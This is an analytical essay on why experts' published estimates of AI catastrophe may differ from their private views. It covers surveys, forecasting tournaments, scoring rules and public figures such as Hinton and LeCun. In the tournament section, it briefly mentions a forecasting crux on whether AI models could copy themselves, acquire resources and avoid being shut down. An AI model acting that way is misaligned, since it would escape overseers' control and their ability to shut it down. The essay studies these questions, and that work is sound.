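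Funding goes to the experts as well as to the people who survey them. Critics argue that safety researchers have an interest in giving high estimates, because their jobs and standing depend on the risk being serious. Others reply that most of these researchers have skills that companies would pay more for, so few can have chosen the work for the salary. They add that the same argument applies to AI developers, who profit from low estimates. Both replies are fair, but they show only that the motive is weak or that others have one too. A funder could also raise the average without changing anyone's estimate. If it gave grants only to the half of the 1,000 researchers who believed 20%, its grantees would all say 20%, compared with an average of 11% for the whole profession.

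In May 2021 Rob Bensinger surveyed people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI. He sent two questions to about 117 people, and the 44 who replied allow a rough comparison by organisation. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%.

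The mean estimate was 80% among respondents from MIRI and about 21% among those from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had made grants to both organisations, so sharing a funder had not made their estimates similar. The difference is consistent with employers influencing estimates, since OpenAI builds AI and MIRI exists to warn about it. But MIRI also hires people who already find its arguments convincing, and only five respondents said they worked there.

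### Named and anonymous estimates

Bensinger had long suspected that experts give lower risk estimates in public than they believe. He argued that experts sound like sober scientists when they call a risk improbable but worth worrying about, and like cranks when they call it probable. Experts with high estimates might also fear causing a panic, or being accused of causing one, and they would have to spend more time defending a view further from what most people assume. If the first few published estimates happened to be optimistic, later optimists would find it easier to speak up.

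Bensinger's results seemed to support him. An acquaintance who had collected about 15 earlier estimates, mostly by people at the organisations Bensinger surveyed, found that the new survey's averages ranked about fourth highest. Another researcher then said he had caught himself giving unusually low probabilities of transformative AI arriving within ten years when he talked to people he expected to put off. Even in a survey he believed was anonymous, he had felt uneasy about writing 65% where he expected respected colleagues to write 10%, though he wrote it anyway.

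Direct testimony like this about reputational pressure is rare, and it matches the models in which experts adjust their estimates towards what their audience expects. But it comes from one person, and his example of such an adjustment was about when AI would arrive rather than how dangerous it would be.

Bensinger let respondents leave out their employer, and 17 of the 44 did. Their mean estimate was 45%, compared with 28% for those who named an employer other than MIRI. The gap could arise because people are franker when nobody can identify them, or because about five of the 17 worked at MIRI and gave answers like their colleagues'.

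Other anonymous surveys fit Bensinger's hypothesis badly. At least three earlier ones asked broadly similar questions, and all produced lower averages than his. One, a companion survey by another team, collected answers from 75 researchers at several of the same organisations and others. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and their mean was 23%. Its definition of such a catastrophe included deliberate misuse of AI, so its figures should have been higher than Bensinger's if the respondents had held the same views.

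The two surveys also differed in their respondents and question formats. Of the people who named an employer, 19% worked at MIRI in Bensinger's survey and 2% in the companion one. Some of Bensinger's respondents had followed an online argument in which he defended high estimates, and all of them could see who was asking, so some may have leaned towards his view. His questions were open, while the other team's respondents had to choose from a list that started with the low numbers and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%, which can make low answers seem more sensible.

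Bensinger had also predicted, based on a private discussion in 2017, that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a disaster from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who qualified (58%) did so. His prediction may have missed because experts voiced more fear in private than they would put in writing. But opinions could also have changed in four years, or he may have talked mostly to people who agreed with him.

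Whether famous experts' public estimates look high or low depends on the comparison. Hinton, Amodei and Musk have given or accepted estimates of 10% to 25%. These are above the 5% median for AI researchers in 2023, which suggests that the three exaggerate, but at or below the 25% median for people at the 2026 summit, which suggests that they hold back. Neither comparison isolates the effect of speaking publicly, because the groups may also hold different opinions. Researchers could measure that effect by telling a random half of a survey's respondents that their names will be published, then comparing the two halves' answers.

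### How the form of a question changes the answer

These surveys differ so much in whom and what they asked that their medians can't be compared directly.

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome and period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Researchers published at leading AI venues (1,321 answered this version) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI; no date | 5% |
| Companion survey | 75 researchers on AI risk | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse; no date | 10% |
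| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause; by 2100 | 25% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 researchers on AI risk | Drastic loss of the future's value because AI did not do what its deployers wanted; no date | 30% |
| Harvard event, 2026 | Members of the audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | In the 40–60% range |

Wording affects answers even within one survey. AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups of respondents different versions of its extinction question. The median was 5% when it asked about any AI advances that lead to extinction or disempowerment, and 10% when it asked only about cases in which people fail to control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Incentives don't explain the difference, because the versions were assigned at random. The more specific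 question probably brought a vivid mechanism to mind. Wording alone changed the median by a factor of two, which is as large as the gap in means between AI researchers and the leaders at the summit.

The format of the answer can matter far more. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and other researchers showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". These answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. People who rarely think about small probabilities may write "5%" to mean "unlikely". If so, a survey that asks for percentages will exaggerate their fear.

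AI Impacts doubts that respondents to its own survey wrote 5% when they meant something tiny. A respondent who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many others wrote 10% or more, and it would be strange if they meant what they said while everyone near 5% did not. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more time to notice such a mistake, gave similar or slightly higher numbers. These are good reasons to think that most AI researchers don't mean one in a million, but they don't show that a respondent who writes 5% would reject 1%.

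Giving experts a list of risk categories can raise their estimates too. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts came from industry, academia, government and the community, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which participants usually see a summary of one another's answers and can then revise their own. This makes herding possible. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% if companies and governments carry on as they do now.

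"Catastrophic" here included any financial loss above $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause, so that figure is less alarming than it sounds next to the 5% from AI Impacts. MIT FutureTech explains that each expert also had to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea would probably spread the points evenly and so give catastrophe 20%. If a quarter of the experts did that and the rest gave it 7%, the average would be just over 10%.

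Sometimes the error is in how experts' answers are reported. LEAP described three scenarios for AI progress and asked its members what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the "rapid" one best matched reality. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the members had predicted a vote share, not a probability. A member who expected 30% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of that share. After readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025, the institute corrected its report.

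## Tournaments and experiments on scoring and herding

Survey respondents earn nothing for being right, but a forecasting tournament can pay for accuracy. If it also keeps forecasts anonymous, forecasters have little to gain from a number that stands out. So if publicity strongly influences experts' public estimates, their estimates in such a tournament should be different. The closest test of this for AI catastrophe so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022.

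### What the 2022 tournament rewarded

According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), the tournament had 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts), who worked through four stages. They first forecast privately, then argued in teams, in writing, on an online platform. One participant later remembered the others as "mostly anonymous usernames".

The Forecasting Research Institute could pay for accuracy only on questions that would resolve soon, so it needed other rewards for questions about 2100. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director explains that teammates voted for the most useful comments and the winners received cash. The institute also paid bonuses for predicting what other participants would forecast, according to its *Announcing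 “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tournament removed most of the publicity, but nobody's pay depended on being right about AI catastrophe.

The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and superforecasters at 2%.

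People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. An AI specialist who inflated her AI estimate to promote her field would have no reason to inflate the others. The correlation suggests instead that people differ in how fragile they think the world is, or in what they mean by a small percentage.

Selection affected both groups. Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the risks weren't real. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks. If so, the gap between all superforecasters and all experts is wider than the tournament showed. But 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the expert group probably had a larger share of worried people than the profession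 does.

### What months of debate changed

Strong herding should have moved the two groups' estimates towards each other once participants could see each other's forecasts. In their private first forecasts, AI experts gave a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.5%. By the end, the experts' estimate had fallen to 3%, while the superforecasters' had moved slightly away from the experts', to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

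Even the experts' change could have had causes other than herding. They may have found the other side's arguments convincing, and Karger also mentions the news of those months. Dropout could have contributed too, since 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. For example, if five experts put the risk at 2% and five put it at 10%, the median is 6%. If three of those at 10% leave, the median falls to 2% even though nobody has changed their estimate.

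This is good evidence that most participants did not simply adopt the numbers around them, even though they could earn money by persuading others. It is weaker evidence about herding in public, because the reputational models concern people whose audience can affect their careers, which anonymous teammates cannot do. Experts may also have herded with their colleagues years earlier, in which case their private first forecasts already included the effect.

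Participants offered more mundane explanations for the lack of movement. One recalled that feedback took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and that other people's notes were hasty and tiring to read. Another suspected that team loyalty had made people stubborn.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field scored almost identically, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend.

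Nearly everyone underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, experts assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

The experts were less accurate than superforecasters about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. The experts expected more change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made them more accurate only about AI. One would expect this if people tend to enter a field because they think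 it will transform the world.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. If the worried forecasters tended to exaggerate in general, or overreacted to what they had just read, they should have scored lower, but they scored about as well as the others. However, a forecaster who exaggerates the risk of extinction to get attention has no reason to exaggerate the price of hydrogen, so the scores can't rule out a distortion that affects only forecasts of catastrophe.

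Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their short-term forecasts hardly differed. Outcomes in 2024 are therefore weak evidence about which group is right about AI risk by 2100.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to try to fix the weak engagement. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and had them read, write and hold video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, while the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

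By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many participants said the discussions were not what had changed their estimates.

The two groups also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. On average, though, the groups expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between their estimates.

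The worried group and the sceptics agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a collapse in human wellbeing, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since the worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. If a journalist had asked both groups for their p(doom) without giving a date or a precise definition, their answers might have been similar.

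This project is some of the best evidence that publicity isn't needed to produce high estimates. After weeks of criticism from sceptics, the worried participants gave estimates of 20% to 25% in a research exercise, close to those Amodei and Hinton give in interviews. However, the institute had chosen these participants because they were worried. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project and much other work on AI risk, had referred some of them, so a participant who became a sceptic might have felt disloyal.

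One reader of the announcement argued that bias was more likely among those worried about AI, because AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. That seems fair about money and status, though superforecasters also have a reputation for not falling for dramatic stories.

### The expert panel beside public figures

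Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, about the risk of catastrophe. It kept the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years, and asked members to assume either slow or rapid AI progress to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The conditional medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the unconditional medians come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

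| Forecasters | Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | None | – | – | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | None | – | – | 2% |

Hubinger's public estimate is the easiest to compare with these because it has a date. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, by 2036, at more than 10%. The panel's median for 2036 must lie between 0.3% and 2%, and its question also included disasters that most people would survive. Hubinger's estimate is therefore at least five times the panel's, for a much worse outcome. If he was assuming rapid progress, it is still at least twice as high. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as catastrophe.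 If the same ratio held for the panel, its median for extinction by 2050 would be about 0.5%, a twentieth of Hubinger's estimate.

If Hinton means that AI will wipe people out in the coming decades, his 10% to 20% is five to ten times the panel's figure for 2050. If he means that AI will take over, the two can't be compared, because the panel's question counted only deaths. Whether Amodei's 25% can be compared also depends on what it refers to. The institute describes it as the chance of extinction within a few decades, while Scribner describes it as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" and gives no date. LeCun's figure, below 0.01%, is at least 500 times lower than the panel's 5% for 2100.

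So the famous numbers lie far from the panel's median, on both sides. Speakers who exaggerate to stand out would produce this pattern, but so would journalists who quote sincere people with unusual views. The median also depends heavily on who is asked. It fell from 12% in the tournament to 5% on the panel, even though the outcome, the date and the institute were the same and AI had advanced faster than the tournament's experts expected. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, and was not recruited mainly from people who study threats to humanity.

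### Paying for honesty when no outcome arrives

Researchers have looked for ways to reward honest forecasts of events that nobody will be able to check. Karger, Tetlock and others described one such method, reciprocal scoring, in 2021. A forecaster is rewarded more the closer she comes to the median forecast of a separate group of skilled people, who are trying to predict her group's median in turn. If M is the other group's median and r is her report, her penalty might be (r − M)², so she does best to report what she expects M to be. If she thinks the others are as capable as she is and have seen the same evidence, her best guess of M is her own credence, so she reports it.

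This fails when a forecaster knows that the others disagree with her. Suppose Vera's credence is 10% and she expects the other group's median to be 2%. She will say 2%, because the rule rewards her for agreeing with that group.

A dislike of lying would limit the damage without removing it. Say that everyone in Vera's group believes 10% and everyone in the other group believes 2%, and that both groups care equally about stating their true credence and about matching each other. Each then reports the midpoint between its own credence and the other group's report:

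a = (10 + b)/2 and b = (2 + a)/2

The solution is a ≈ 7.3 and b ≈ 4.7. Nobody has changed her mind, but the gap between the published numbers falls from eight points to under three, so it looks as if debate has brought the groups together.

The tournament avoided this by asking participants for both their own estimates and their predictions of what others would say, and paying for agreement only on the predictions. Participants who were best at predicting others gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. However, those who did best on the 38 resolved questions were no less worried than the rest, so being good at predicting colleagues may not make someone's risk estimates more trustworthy.

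LEAP also uses its own members' opinions to settle some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes a question on the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Connacher Murphy, who helped write LEAP's first report, defends the practice because it lets the institute pay for good answers to questions that have no agreed outcome. He was replying to Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), which criticised a question about vote shares because the institute had first reported the answers as probabilities. The question about general intelligence avoids that confusion because members forecast the probability of a majority, but a member who expects her colleagues to be wrong still has to forecast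 their mistaken opinion.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted instead of answers that are simply common. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. The main part of her score is

log(actual share who gave her answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A further part rewards her for predicting the shares well.

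The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose everyone knows that the share of experts who privately put the risk above 5% is either 60% or 20%, and that both are equally likely. An expert who holds that view herself should consider the 60% share more likely, and will predict a share of 50% on average. One who doesn't will predict 33%. If the true share is 60%, "above 5%" will be more common than people predicted, so everyone who gave that answer gets a positive score. A popular answer has no such advantage if everyone knew how popular it would be. If everyone else is honest, an expert who holds the view expects a score of 0.11 for admitting it and −0.19 for hiding it. An expert who doesn't hold it expects 0.05 for honesty and −0.28 for pretending to hold it.

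This scoring method would be hard to use on AI experts, because they already know roughly how their colleagues answer. If everyone had learned from published surveys that the share was exactly 60%, the predicted and actual shares would be equal, every answer would score log(1) = 0, and nobody would gain by being honest. The payment must also outweigh whatever else depends on the answer. A few hundred dollars could persuade an anonymous researcher to think harder, but would hardly influence a chief executive talking to investors.

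### Smaller harms and AI forecasters

Another approach is to score people on harms small enough to observe. LEAP asked for the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade should usually expect events of this size first, unless she thinks the disaster would come without warning.

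Forecasts like these would at least give speakers a record of accuracy to protect. But superforecasters were much less worried than experts about extinction in the 2022 tournament and slightly more worried about the smaller harm here, so an accident that killed 50 people would do little to show who is right about extinction.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, in which four AI models forecast both kinds of harm each week. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with reasons. At launch, the models' median for an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, using the same threshold of 10% of humanity. The 2050 and 2100 figures are more than double the expert panel's. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

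A model's forecast isn't necessarily independent just because the model has no career to protect or book to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic made all four models, and the companies' training could affect how the models discuss the dangers of AI. The models also learned from text that includes decades of human argument about AI catastrophe, and they can look up the panel's forecasts or Hinton's before answering. They may therefore repeat any distortions in people's public estimates.

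*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that both keep underestimating AI. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. AI appears to have solved one in September. This matters for AIRO because its models' risk estimates depend on how fast AI improves. When each model assumed faster improvement over the next six months than it had forecast, the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

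### Herding and reasonable deference

An expert who moves her estimate towards a colleague's may be protecting her reputation, or she may be learning from the colleague's evidence, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's statistical herding. Hinton has said that he lowers his estimate out of respect for less worried colleagues. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much they know that he doesn't.

Even without herding, deference can mislead a field if people lose track of where a number came from. In the 2022 tournament, one expert based a forecast on the philosopher Toby Ord's book about existential risk, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. That was too dismissive, because a careful person's opinion is some evidence. But if 20 experts take their estimates from Ord, their agreement is about as much evidence as one estimate, and a newcomer who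 treats them as 20 independent estimates will adjust their own view too much.

Participants in the 2023 project expected to defer to one another. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Such deference may be sensible, since peers notice things that one person misses. It could also keep a whole group from changing its view, if each member waits for the others to do so first.

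At a Harvard University event in March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the answers of 89 people who completed questionnaires both just before and just after hearing them. The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people kept their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it.

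People who knew less about the subject were more likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Reasonable deference would produce this pattern, since people with little information have the most to learn from a speaker. The answers were anonymous, so nobody could improve their standing by agreeing with Soares. Otherwise, reputational herding could also have produced the pattern, because people with less standing usually have more reason to conform.

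The newcomers may still have moved too far. They had chosen to hear a man argue that AI will kill everyone, and a good speaker can make a strong case for a false conclusion. Some may have wanted to agree with others in the room, even in an anonymous poll. They also became more confident, which is appropriate only if the arguments were good and not just vivid. Because everyone heard the same arguments, 29 upward moves are much weaker evidence than 29 people reaching that view separately.

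### Capability forecasts and the charge of hype

Critics who say AI insiders exaggerate the danger often say they exaggerate AI's abilities too, and forecasts of those abilities can be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. A reader who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

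Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the LEAP panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones until about 2054. Researchers promoting their field to attract funding would be very unlikely to give such a late date.

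Forecasts of AI progress have not all erred in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and one other benchmark, fairly close on two more, and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Some forecasters who worry about catastrophe predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances rapidly to superintelligence. They later raised that figure to 75%.

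Todd's comparison is informal. He chose the forecasts himself, and the results favor the view he had argued publicly in 2025, that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But the errors are large enough that a different selection would probably not reverse the finding for superforecasters. Company leaders' forecasts did lean in the direction that suits investors, as we would expect if employer ties bias forecasts, though by much less than the word "hype" implies. On the economy, however, Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or growth.

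None of this shows whether the estimates of catastrophe are honest or accurate. Such an estimate combines the chance that AI becomes very powerful with the chance that powerful AI leads to disaster, and events have tested only part of the first. The 22 people in the 2023 project nearly agreed about powerful AI by 2100, yet their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 100. A chief executive can also be accurate about his product and still slant what he says about its dangers, because different audiences reward the two statements. Going by the LEAP panel's medians, someone who became certain of rapid progress would raise her estimate for 2100 from 5% to 10%. That is the bottom of Hinton's range, but the panel's estimate is for an outcome that most of humanity could survive.

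## Cases in which a speaker's incentives changed or ran against the statement

Surveys compare people in different jobs, who may have disagreed about AI risk before they took those jobs. Comparing one person's statements before and after a job change avoids that problem. If she gives a low estimate of the risk while working for an AI company and a higher one after she leaves, her employment may have influenced the lower estimate. Several well-known speakers on AI risk have changed jobs, and a few have said things that seemed likely to cost them money.

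### What a costly statement shows

American federal courts normally exclude second-hand accounts of what a person said. But if the speaker can't testify, the courts may admit a statement so damaging to her finances that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

The same reasoning applies to Vera, the invented expert. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that she privately considers AI very dangerous. If a warning would win her clients, she might give one 90% of the time if she held that view and 60% of the time if she didn't. Hearing the warning would raise the listener's estimate only to 60% (0.9/1.5). If a warning would cost her a fortune, she might give one 30% of the time if she held that view and 2% of the time if she didn't. Hearing the warning would then raise the estimate to 94% (0.30/0.32).

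The prospect of fame weakens this inference. If the warning would also put Vera on television, she might accept the loss without believing what she said. If the chance that she would do so rises from 2% to 10%, the listener's estimate falls to 75%. Only the fame she expected when she spoke matters. If she later becomes a campaigner whose income depends on the danger being serious, her later warnings are weaker evidence, but her first is as strong as before.

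High costs also keep sincere people quiet. When a warning would cost Vera a fortune, she stays silent 70% of the time even if she believes AI is very dangerous, so her silence should lower the listener's estimate only from 50% to 42%.

A sincere speaker can still be wrong. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transport worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May. The spending left no reasonable doubt that he believed the prediction.

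### Hinton before and after Google

In March 2023, when Hinton still worked part-time at Google, a CBS interviewer asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He replied that it was "not inconceivable" and that he would say no more. He resigned within weeks, aged 75, explaining that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly.

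Hinton sounded more alarmed after he left Google, as would be expected if the company's interests had been restraining him. He had refused to put a probability on AI catastrophe, but after leaving he gave one regularly. A publicity motive could also explain the change, because newspapers are eager to cover a pioneer who turns against his own technology. Career concerns cannot have mattered much to a man of his age who had already won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

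However, Hinton's beliefs changed at about the same time. He said he had recently come to think that digital minds might be a better form of intelligence than biological ones, because many copies of a model can share what each has learned. This change in his beliefs could explain both his resignation and his warnings. Still, his account of why he left is direct testimony that an employer can affect what an expert says, though in his case the effect seems to have been silence rather than a falsely low estimate.

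Winning the Nobel Prize did not lead Geoffrey Hinton to raise his public estimate very far. In December 2024, two months after the award, he told BBC radio that his earlier 10% had become 10% to 20%, and he has kept to that range. He had a more newsworthy figure available, since he said in a 2024 interview that he actually thought the existential threat was above 50% but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower.

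Herding or reasonable deference to colleagues can explain why Hinton's public estimate is lower than his private one, but publicity can't. Suppose his own judgement is 50% and he gives equal weight to a colleague who says 1%. The simple average is about 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds, 1 to 1 and 1 to 99, gives about 9%. His public range lies between these results, so it could be his sincere estimate once he allows for what his colleagues know. His wording leaves some doubt, since he described the higher number as what he thinks and the lower one as what he says.

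Whatever his reason, anyone who averages Hinton's figure with LeCun's may count LeCun's opinion twice, once directly and once through Hinton's discount.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the right to warn

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and the agreement barred signatories from revealing that it existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

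Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI then changed its policy, so he kept them, but his refusal is still good evidence of sincerity because he expected to lose them at the time.

He also gave estimates before and after working at the company. In 2021, in a review of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 65%. In June 2024, the *New York Times* reported his p(doom) as 70%. The two questions were not identical, but working at OpenAI and owning its shares seem to have changed his estimate very little. If his colleagues resembled the OpenAI staff who averaged about 21% in Bensinger's 2021 survey, he did not herd towards them either. He became much better known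 after giving these estimates, so fame can't explain the first.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees withheld their names, while five of the seven former employees gave theirs. Career concerns and employer ties both predict this pattern. It also shows that people who fear for their jobs can withhold their names without changing what they say.

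The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks from AI come from legal conduct. Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has protected employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and it protects reports to the authorities or to managers inside the company. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, protects some public disclosures, usually after a report to the authorities has achieved nothing.

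These laws do little for an employee who posts her p(doom) on X, because she is stating an opinion, not reporting a breach. She depends mainly on her employer's tolerance. The companies' own rules have probably made more difference than the law. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, and in July 2024 it released the people who had signed them.

### LeCun at Meta and afterwards

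LeCun gave his estimate of below 0.01% while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave its main models away and would have been hurt by strict rules on powerful AI. His estimate apparently didn't rise after he left at the end of 2025, as it should have if Meta's interests had been lowering it. Scribner reports a comparison with a nuclear holocaust that LeCun made while at AMI Labs, and it is as dismissive as his earlier estimate.

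After leaving Meta, LeCun told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the company had "fudged" some of the published test results for one of its models. Since he was willing to say that about his former employer, he would presumably also have said that he had been understating the danger of AI, if he thought so.

LeCun's case is a weaker test than Hinton's because LeCun's incentives changed less. His company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to large language models, so it benefits if investors think today's systems will never reach human-level intelligence. People who think that also tend to see little danger in those systems. After years of publicly reassuring people, LeCun would also find it embarrassing to change his mind, and reporters know him as an optimist they can call. Herding would push his estimate of the risk up, at least if his peers are Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who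 shared the Turing Award with him and are both worried about AI, but he has shown no sign of moving towards their view.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In seven posts he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives".

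*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a more moderate argument than its title suggests. The researcher thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster. He suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and said he was leaving the industry.

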